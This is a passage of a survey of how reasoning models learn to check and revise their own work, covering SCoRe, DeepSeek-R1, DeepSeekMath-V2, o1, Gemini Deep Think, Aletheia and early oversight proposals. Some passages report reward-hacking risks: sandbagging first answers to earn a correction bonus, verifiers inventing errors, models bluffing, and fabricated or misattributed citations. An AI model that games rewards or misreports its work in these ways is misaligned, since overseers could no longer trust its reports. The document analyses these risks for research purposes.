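| Reinforcement learning for self-correction | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

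A model trained only on successful corrections did not learn when to keep an answer unchanged. When the examples also included correct answers that stayed the same, the model made few or no changes, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse". Copying the first attempt is easy to learn and fits most of the examples.

The other problem was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training. As training went on, the model got better at repairing those mistakes but worse at repairing its new ones. In programming tests, imitation raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, but when the same model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

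Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it does not alone prevent collapse. In training, a model can get as much reward by writing its best first answer and repeating it as by learning to revise. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only the second attempt and penalised first attempts for drifting from the original model's answers, so the model could increase its reward only by revising better. In the second, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second attempt, equal to a constant times the change in correctness. With a constant of 2, correcting a wrong answer would add 2 to the reward and spoiling a right one would subtract 2.

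A wrong answer followed by a right one would then earn 3 in total, while two right answers would earn only 2, which could in principle train a model to give a wrong first answer and then correct it. This evidently did not happen to any significant extent, because accuracy on first attempts rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent.

After training, the model's second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than its first, whereas before training it had scored 11.2 points lower. Most of this change came from the model keeping its right answers. It changed about 2 percent of them to wrong ones, down from 30 percent, and corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, up from about 10 percent. If those rates stayed constant over many rounds of revision, accuracy would settle at about 86 percent, compared with 24 percent at the rates from before training, although Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one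 round.

The baseline was unusually bad, however. Its prompt included the statement that "there might be an error in the solution above", the kind of suggestive wording that Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues had criticised. With a Self-Refine prompt, the untrained model lost only 1 point when it revised its answers. Compared with that result, training produced a gain of 5.4 points, about half from correcting more wrong answers and half from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

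Revision also became a reasonable use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, voting alone added 7.4 points, while splitting the budget evenly between first attempts and corrections added 10.5. After training on a different set of programming tasks, the model's second attempt raised its accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4 to 64.6 percent, a gain of 20 problems.

### Checking without a reward for it

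Kumar and colleagues designed a reward for correction, whereas Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded only correct final answers and the required format. They trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They left out worked examples because people's written solutions often omit the steps where the writer reconsiders or checks the work.

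For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the reward for layout. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. So if answers that recheck a step are right more often, rechecking becomes more common even though nothing rewards it directly.

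During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with a single answer, and a vote over 16 answers reached 86.7 percent. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. If that is a count per answer, longer answers alone could explain the increase, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. The word "wait" followed a different pattern. It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may have contributed.

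### Was the checking already there?

Guo and colleagues concluded that reflection and verification emerged during reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2025) describes a similar pattern in another large training run, where the model did little checking at first and clearly backtracked later.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already reconsidered its work occasionally. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found the ability even earlier in training. Partly trained models given faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," could recognise and correct the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found unprompted reflection in a small pretrained model, but much less often than in a version fine-tuned on R1's output.

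One likely source of the checking is the base model's training text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in this text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model was trained on a large amount of written reasoning. R1-Zero therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning would produce checking in a model trained without any written reasoning.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of openly published models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. One model improved from 10.8 to 91.4 percent and wrote "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. When developers fine-tuned models on written reasoning, 13 of 14 picked up the word.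 OLMo-3 picked it up during a middle stage of training on text that included such reasoning, and reinforcement learning then made it more than twice as common.

These counts show that the word "wait" is a poor measure of checking, but they do not establish where checking comes from, because a model can check its work without writing the word. In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

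Another of their tests gives better evidence about judgement. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1 to 73.7 percent after an error and from 19.9 to 25.4 percent after correct steps. In the verifier formula, t/f rose from 2.4 to 2.9. So training made an existing habit more frequent and somewhat more accurate, at least for planted errors in one model.

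Liu, Chen and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. A model may reflect more when it has started badly, so this does not prove that the reflection was useless.

They also found that the training method favours long wrong answers. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Longer answers are therefore weak evidence of more checking. But this effect may have been small in R1-Zero, because its wrong answers were about 1.65 times as long as its right ones, almost the same ratio as in the base model.

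### Proofs, and complaints about proofs

Rewarding a model for its final answer cannot teach it to write proofs, because a proof often has no final number to compare, and faulty reasoning can produce a right number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious gaps. A model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Earlier self-correction had failed because of this same weakness.

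The researchers trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a badly flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

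A verifier can earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while reporting errors that don't exist, much as CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the errors reported by the first were real and justified its score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by this judgement, so inventing errors lowered the reward. The second verifier's average rating of the first one's error reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

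They then trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76 percent of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment 24 percent. The table shows the most the generator could earn in each case:

| True score of the proof | Score the generator gave it | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
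| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for reporting a failure than for hiding it. But a bad proof with an honest assessment gets a much lower reward than a good proof, so the generator gains nothing by writing bad proofs that are easy to judge. Its best strategy is to find and repair the faults before finishing.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues used more computation to produce them. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the second verifier voted on every complaint. If the votes upheld enough complaints, the proof received the lowest score that any analysis had given it. If they upheld none, it received a score of 1. The remaining proofs were sent to mathematicians or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring,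 and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts. This is another case of training on voted answers, but here the votes were on complaints instead of solutions.

On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained generator's proofs improved through revision as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. The proofs it selected as the best of 32, using its own scores, were clearly better than average. The project's verifier graded the proofs, so these results depend on its accuracy.

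For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with 8 of its checks, and wrote a new proof from each pair, which produced 512 new proofs per round. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

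This search could generate more than 8,000 proofs for one problem, and Shao and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

### Learning when to stop

A model that can judge its answers could also decide how much computation a question needs. *SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to end each attempt with a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model stops when the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise it revises, up to ten attempts.

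Part of the reward is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70 percent of the time on a type of question, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a confidence of 1.0 and 0.75 for 0.5. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. A further penalty applies when the model confidently rates a wrong answer as correct, because that would end the revision too early. During training, the model always made three attempts, so that it also learned from what happened after a wrong decision to stop.

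Across seven sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 56.3 percent with about three attempts per problem. When the researchers made the same model stop after a fixed number of attempts, the best average was 45.0 percent. On GSM8K, at least one of ten attempts was right on 92.5 percent of problems, but the tenth was right on only 73.6 percent. So the model often replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and most of the benefit of stopping came from preventing this.

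A five-sample vote reached 52.9 percent with about the same number of tokens, and a ten-sample vote reached 56.4 percent with twice as many. Both votes used a model that was trained differently, so stopping may not explain the whole difference.

The model's judgement was still far from reliable. It stopped early on 86.3 percent of problems, and about a third of those answers (29.9 percent of all problems) were wrong. A stricter threshold for stopping did not help, because the model then revised more correct answers.

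### Where training had a reliable grader

The later successes do not contradict the negative results that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023, which concerned models that researchers had only prompted to correct themselves. The successes show that training can teach a model much of the judgement those models lacked when its work is graded using something outside the model, such as an answer key for mathematics, tests for programs or mathematicians' scores for proofs. The trained model can then answer new questions of the same kind without the grader.

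Training becomes unreliable where no such grader exists. For general requests, Guo and colleagues used a reward model that predicted which answers people would find helpful. As training continued, the predicted scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning was still an open problem for tasks such as writing.

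Nor did the checking that R1 learned carry over to such tasks, since it gained nothing from unguided revision on Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

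## What is known about released reasoning systems

DeepSeek published its training method for R1, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose much less about the reasoning systems they sell. Outsiders can measure a system's scores, speed and price, but unless the developer tells them, they cannot know how many answers the system sampled before replying or whether a checker rejected any.

### What OpenAI showed about o1

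When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on that year's AIME mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the computation used to answer. Both plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor, so steady gains in accuracy required larger and larger increases in computation. OpenAI gave no token counts, so outsiders could not work out how much computation an extra point of accuracy required.

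The charts cover single answers. OpenAI also reported the results of voting over 64 answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% → 13.4% | 44.6% → 56.7% | 74.4% → 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% → 56.1% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 77.3% → 78.0% |

Voting removed about a third of o1's errors on AIME but only about 3 percent of them on GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond's biology questions, it lowered o1's score from 69.2 to 68.4 percent. Voting likely helped less in science because o1 made most of its remaining mistakes there every time.

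OpenAI got o1's best AIME result by sampling 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with "a learned scoring function". Cobbe and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 with a much weaker model. With it, o1 solved an average of 13.9 of the 15 problems, compared with 11.1 when it gave a single answer. OpenAI's announcement opens by saying that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States, but that ranking rests on the score of 13.9, and a customer who asked o1 a question once got only the single-answer performance.

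In programming, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public tests, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while a random choice of 50 would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. With that many submissions, the contest's grader in effect replaces the selection method, so the model could evidently write far better programs than its selection method could identify.

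OpenAI shows users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the chain itself. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor chains of thought that it has not trained to be presentable. Researchers outside the company therefore cannot count how often o1 checks a step or see what happens when it does.

Outside researchers could test the models' answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports only modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, despite the model's strong results in mathematics and programming. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent for the company's 2026 model on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

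### Four reconstructions of o1

OpenAI's description of the training amounts to a few sentences, which mention large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, combined those sentences with published research, conversations with experts and rumours from social media. They assumed that o1 is one language model writing one continuous chain, and that it learned its habits instead of copying them from experts. They then considered four ways of training it:

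- Guess and check. The developer samples many chains, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains the model on them. This is simple and had worked before, but they saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself.
- Process rewards. A learned verifier scores each step, and those scores guide the training. If the verifier is itself a language model, its checks could become part of the chain. In one of OpenAI's sample chains, o1 considers an option and then writes "Is that a good explanation? Hmm."
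- Search in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing itself. The system explores a tree of partial solutions, labels the outcomes, and trains both the model and its guide on them. This had the best record in games, but it is costly and complicated, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it.
- Learning to correct. The developer builds chains that contain a mistake and its repair, and trains the model on the whole sequence. This would explain o1's behaviour most directly, but there was little published evidence that it worked at scale.

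*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed a reconstruction of o1 that combines several of these, with a prepared starting model, a designed reward, search and reinforcement learning. R1 then reached comparable results with rewards for right answers and little else. This makes the simpler accounts more believable, because tree search is no longer needed to explain a model like o1, but it doesn't show which method OpenAI used.

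### Parallel branches in Gemini Deep Think

Google has given more detail about Gemini Deep Think, its strongest reasoning mode. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that Deep Think explores several branches of a proof in parallel and can combine them before answering. For their research version, they added a long sequence of verification calls after this exploration to test the candidates it found. Human experts then checked the results.

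Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, measured how Deep Think's accuracy changed with the amount of computation used at inference. They ran it once per problem at each of several compute levels, on 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty that require full proofs, and had human experts grade the results. Accuracy rose substantially as computation increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. After half a year of better training, a version from January 2026 needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the version that had reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

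At its largest scale, the newer version also solved the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the older version had failed to solve. The problem had been public for six months by then, and Feng and colleagues do not claim that the model had never seen it.

On doctoral-level exercises, accuracy rose similarly with compute but stayed much lower. Mathematicians who tried the model found that its mistakes and fabrications made it hard to use for the longer arguments in research. Feng and colleagues concluded that more inference-time compute would not be enough, and built a separate checker.

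### A generator, a verifier and a reviser

Their system, Aletheia, uses Deep Think in three roles. The generator writes a solution and the verifier checks it. The verifier can approve the solution, pass it to the reviser for minor repairs, or send the problem back to the generator for a new attempt (Google DeepMind, 2026). The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution. If the number of attempts reaches a limit first, Aletheia reports failure.

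The restart lets Aletheia abandon a hopeless approach, on which a model limited to revision could spend all its rounds.

Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they noticed that a model often detects a flaw when it is given the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that the long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion look likely. In the restaurant example, if the chain assumes four payers on its second line, everything after it will be consistent with that assumption. A verifier given only the question and the answer is more likely to check who pays.

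On the 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93 percent, higher than Deep Think at every compute level tested with the same underlying model. Google DeepMind gives Deep Think's best score as 90 percent, which is about one problem fewer. The saving in compute is better evidence for Aletheia's design, since Aletheia outscored Deep Think even where Deep Think used more compute. But the comparison is only approximate, because the number of rounds varies by problem and Feng and colleagues therefore could not fix Aletheia's compute in advance.

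The verifier also made the system more likely to give up. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60 percent of the doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues think many mathematicians would accept fewer answers to avoid reading so many wrong ones.

Aletheia then worked on research problems. It calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human help, and it settled four open questions from a database of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the open Erdős problems it solved turned out to be elementary. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it also solved 6 of the 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet released. Aletheia used web search on research problems because it invented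 references without it. With search, it invented fewer references but sometimes cited real papers for results they do not contain, an error that a verifier reading only the proof could easily miss.

### The 2025 Olympiad with ordinary models

A system of this kind does not need a special model. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts, and they published them. Their procedure works as follows:

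1. The model writes a solution under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. The same model, now instructed to find faults and not to repair them, goes through the solution step by step. It writes a report that classes each problem as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
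5. The model revises the solution in light of the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

A verification-and-refinement pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). All three failed on the sixth. An outside evaluation had given the same models 32 attempts at each problem and let each model choose its best, and they scored between 21.4 and 38.1 percent.

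The five checks are a sensible defence against a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong proofs. If each check independently had a 20 percent chance of missing a particular error, a proof with that error would pass all five about one time in 3,000. If each check also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, that proof would pass all five only 59 percent of the time, which is acceptable when the program can try again. The real benefit must be smaller, because the same model makes all five checks and will tend to miss the same errors. Huang and Yang thought their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

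Part of the gain probably came from additional reasoning tokens rather than from criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more, and the solutions improved noticeably before the verifier saw them.

The baseline also had less computation than it seems. An accepted solution takes at least seven calls, so five successful runs of the procedure use more calls than generating the baseline's 32 solutions, and Huang and Yang state only that they ran the procedure "some number of times". For two of the problems, they first gave Gemini a hint about the method, and solving them without the hint took more computation. Separately, outside evaluators ran the published program on a 2025 competition for university students. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed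 third among 434 contestants. The model alone scored 57.7 percent. This is good evidence that the procedure works on new problems, but it doesn't show that the procedure is the best use of its computation.

### Checkers outside the model

In all these systems, a language model decides whether the proof is right, so it can accept a wrong proof. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes another system of AI provers and verifiers, which solved five of the six 2025 problems. Human experts later found that some of its solutions to a set of number-theory conjectures were wrong, even though the researchers had formalised part of the work.

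Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which an ordinary program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check involves no judgement and gives the same result every time, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, a result that does not depend on how well Claude can judge its own proofs.

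An AI system can check its work with a proof assistant or by running code. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a team of 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 rewrote the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 30 hours, a task that had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. The agents could write and discard faulty steps freely because Lean would reject any step that did not follow. Running code is a weaker outside check because a false formula can pass numerical tests, but the computed result still doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's argument is. In one project by Woodruff and colleagues, on the physics of cosmic strings, the model wrote programs to test its formulas numerically and used the error messages to drop wrong approaches.

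### What the companies disclose about their models of late 2026

Anthropic has published the most about running many copies of a model at once. In its Claude Research agent, a lead model plans a search and assigns parts of it to several others working in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, the card reports that parallel agents scored 93.3 percent on BrowseComp, a test of web research, higher than any single-agent setup.

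By November, Fable 5.2 was coordinating teams of more than 1,000 agents. Mediasat describes one experiment in which the agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. The agents mostly divided the work rather than voting on answers. Their code review is closer to self-verification, since copies of one model write and judge the code, although running the tests also gives them outside information.

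OpenAI's clearest statement about parallel sampling is in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, an older model. The card describes the Pro version as the same reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI also planned a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026), but the shared name is weak evidence of a shared method. The same article reports that OpenAI added 20 percent to Astra's computation for safety monitoring. This extra inference-time compute is meant to monitor the model's conduct, not improve its answers.

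In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google presented its October 2026 model as its strongest, with advances in cybersecurity and long tasks. These claims are about ability, while the papers on Deep Think and Aletheia describe Google's methods better. But those papers predate Gemini 4, so they cannot establish how it works.

Customers can learn a little more from the effort settings and the bill. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a task that uses half a million costs $20. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports Anthropic's advice to use the cheaper Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most work and to move up for harder tasks. Anyone can therefore plot a model's accuracy against its price to see whether more computation helps on a given task, but the plot would not show whether that computation was used for longer reasoning, more attempts or more checking.

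### Where the reasoning systems came from

Some of the people who built verifiers at OpenAI later worked on reasoning models. Vineet Kosaraju co-wrote both the 2021 verifier paper with Cobbe and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which is about verifiers that score each step of a solution. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also names Kosaraju as an author in its citation of the o1 system card. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the 2023 paper, appears as a member of the o1 team in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

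The link to critiques is looser. Saunders, who led the 2022 work on critiques, had worked with Cobbe and Kosaraju in 2021 on WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Rush and Ritter cite WebGPT as an early use of best-of-N. OpenAI also uses automated code checks while training its coding models, as Trębacz and colleagues described. So the researchers knew one another's work and critics are used in training, but neither fact shows that critiques shaped o1. An author list also does not record what each person contributed.

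Similar methods are better evidence of influence than similar names. The ranking of 1,000 AIME answers in the o1 announcement closely follows the 2021 procedure, and the two came from the same company and share an author. Huang and Yang name Self-Refine and RCI as the foundational works for their Olympiad pipeline. There is no comparable public evidence for the origins of o1's self-correction within a single chain.

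That habit may have other origins. Noam Brown, another member of the o1 team, had earlier built Libratus, a poker program that beat the best human players. Rush and Ritter quote Brown as recalling that poker researchers had not known how much difference more search would make, and that seeing those results sooner would have changed the direction of the work. Sequoia Capital describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the mathematicians' discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), Rute compared o1 on the day of its announcement to programs that search for formal proofs and improve by reinforcement learning. One of these, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, looks for proofs in Lean and trains on those that Lean accepts.

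In a video that Rush and Ritter quote, a member of OpenAI's team describes first thinking of having people write out their reasoning for the model to imitate. The "aha" moment came when a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce and improve its own chains of thought did better. On this account, the decisive step was rewarding the model for results that could be checked, and its checking habits followed from that. The speaker was looking back and had a stake in the method, but the account fits what DeepSeek later found.

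These origins are not mutually exclusive. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions labelled by whether their final answers were correct, and reinforcement learning can use the same labels as rewards. Crediting only one line of work would leave out the components it repeatedly took from the others.

### Dividing the gain among the techniques

None of these disclosures measures how much of a system's performance comes from voting, checking or revising. Woodruff and colleagues used parallel branches and a chain of verification calls, but they also trained the model with new reinforcement learning methods, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and had experts check the output.

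Comparisons between products also make it hard to separate causes. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Deep Think scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview on ARC-AGI-2 (84.6 percent against 31.1) but only slightly higher on a test of reasoning about images (81.5 against 81.0). *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* points out that Google has disclosed little about how it built either system, so the difference could come from training as well as from parallel reasoning. *Behold Mythos!* similarly notes that Anthropic did not reveal the size, architecture, training data or training methods of its 2026 models.

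In Anthropic's figures for Claude Research, the number of tokens used explained about 80 percent of the differences in performance. This is a correlation across test runs. Tokens are used for planning, searching and reading as well as checking, so the figure doesn't measure how much each contributed. Moving to a newer model also improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

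Even a developer with full access could not always say how much each technique contributed to a system's accuracy. In the earlier verifier example, drawing ten answers and returning one at random would leave accuracy at 20 percent, and applying the verifier to a single answer lowered it to 18 percent, but drawing ten answers and applying the verifier to them raised it to 66 percent. The whole gain comes from combining the two techniques, so it can't be divided between them.

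Developers could publish much better evidence. The most useful test would run one trained model with every combination of components switched on or off, at the same total compute, which means eight versions for three components. OpenAI came close for one component when it compared its chosen programs with a random 50 and found that selection added 57 points. Reports could also give the number of samples, the tokens per sample and the coverage beside each score, so that readers could tell whether a model failed to find the answer or found it but failed to recognise it.

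When a model has learned to check its work inside its chain of thought, a developer can't simply turn the checking off to measure its effect. The developer could instead compare the first complete answer in each chain with the final one. This would give the rates at which further reasoning corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones, which determine whether revision helps. The comparison requires the raw chains, which OpenAI hid from o1's users.

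## Whether the gain from compute was foreseeable: the written record

Whether researchers could have foreseen inference-time scaling depends on which of three predictions is meant. The first is that using more computation on a question would improve the answer. The second is that the improvement would be large enough to substitute for a much bigger model. The third and boldest is that developers could multiply the gain by training a model on its improved answers and then using extra computation on the trained model as well. A researcher in 2021 could easily have believed the first without believing the others, for example by knowing that a verifier beats a single guess at school arithmetic but not expecting o1.

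Dated documents are the best evidence of what people expected, because later events tend to change how people remember their expectations. But the documents are an incomplete record, because companies do not publish everything their researchers expect.

### Oversight proposals of 2017 and 2018

The boldest prediction was stated clearly as early as October 2017, when DeepMind presented the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Before the program plays, its neural network suggests moves and a 1,600-step search looks ahead. The network learns to predict what the search will choose. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better choices to learn from.

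That month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed the same loop for other tasks in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. A program would call a model many times to reach a better judgement than one call could, and developers would then train the model to reach that judgement directly. The calls might break a question into parts or let the model "think longer" about it. Christiano believed that thinking longer could make a well-intentioned model both smarter and more aligned, so he intended the gain in ability.

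A year later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop under the name iterated amplification. In one of its five toy tasks, the model has to predict where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find the item's position after 32 shuffles, the system queries the model for its position after 16, then for where 16 more would move it from there. The model trains on such answers until it can give the position after 32 shuffles in a single call, and it can then help with longer sequences.

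The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a fixed program split the questions, so the experiment could not show that people can usefully split up real problems.

Amplification works only if several copies of a model can do better together than one copy can, so the proposal depends on the first prediction but not the second. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if ten copies did only "10% better" than one, the model would still have something to learn from. They also noted that the copies could run one after another, which is how self-refinement and long chains of thought use computation.

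"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" proposes a method for tasks that neither a program nor an unaided person can grade. According to an appendix, with an external measure of quality a person would not need to split up the questions, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. Reasoning models have mostly been trained in this simpler way. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against answer keys and program tests, which makes AlphaGo Zero a better guide to what happened than the proposal it inspired. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play, while a model answering open questions gets no such signal.

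In a reply that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with AlphaGo, arguing that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. His objection was about safety, and it gave no reason to doubt that extra calls would make a system more capable.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge. In one example, the first copy recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second recommends Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debates are for training, and the finished model can answer without debating, but the paper noted in a parenthesis that agents "could simulate debates at test time to strengthen answers".

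Irving and colleagues also thought that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, and that strong models might learn to do it internally without explicit training. R1-Zero did something close to this more than six years later. But Irving and colleagues were addressing a different worry, that a model might need extra capacity to play the debate game and so end up weaker than one trained without it, and they offered internal debate as a reason for hope. A reader in 2018 could have concluded that debate would reduce performance.

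*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), from DeepMind, proposed a chain in which each trained model helps people judge the next. For example, a person judging a model-written novel might get help from other models that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. The proposal assumes that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, which is also called the generation-verification gap. The paper also listed the amount of tree search among the familiar ways to raise or lower an agent's performance.

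By 2018, the people designing oversight methods had adopted the working assumption that more calls to a model should give better judgements. They explained why in their proposals but did not estimate how much better the judgements would be. Most of the extra computation would have gone into training, where users would never have seen it.

### Estimates of the exchange before 2024

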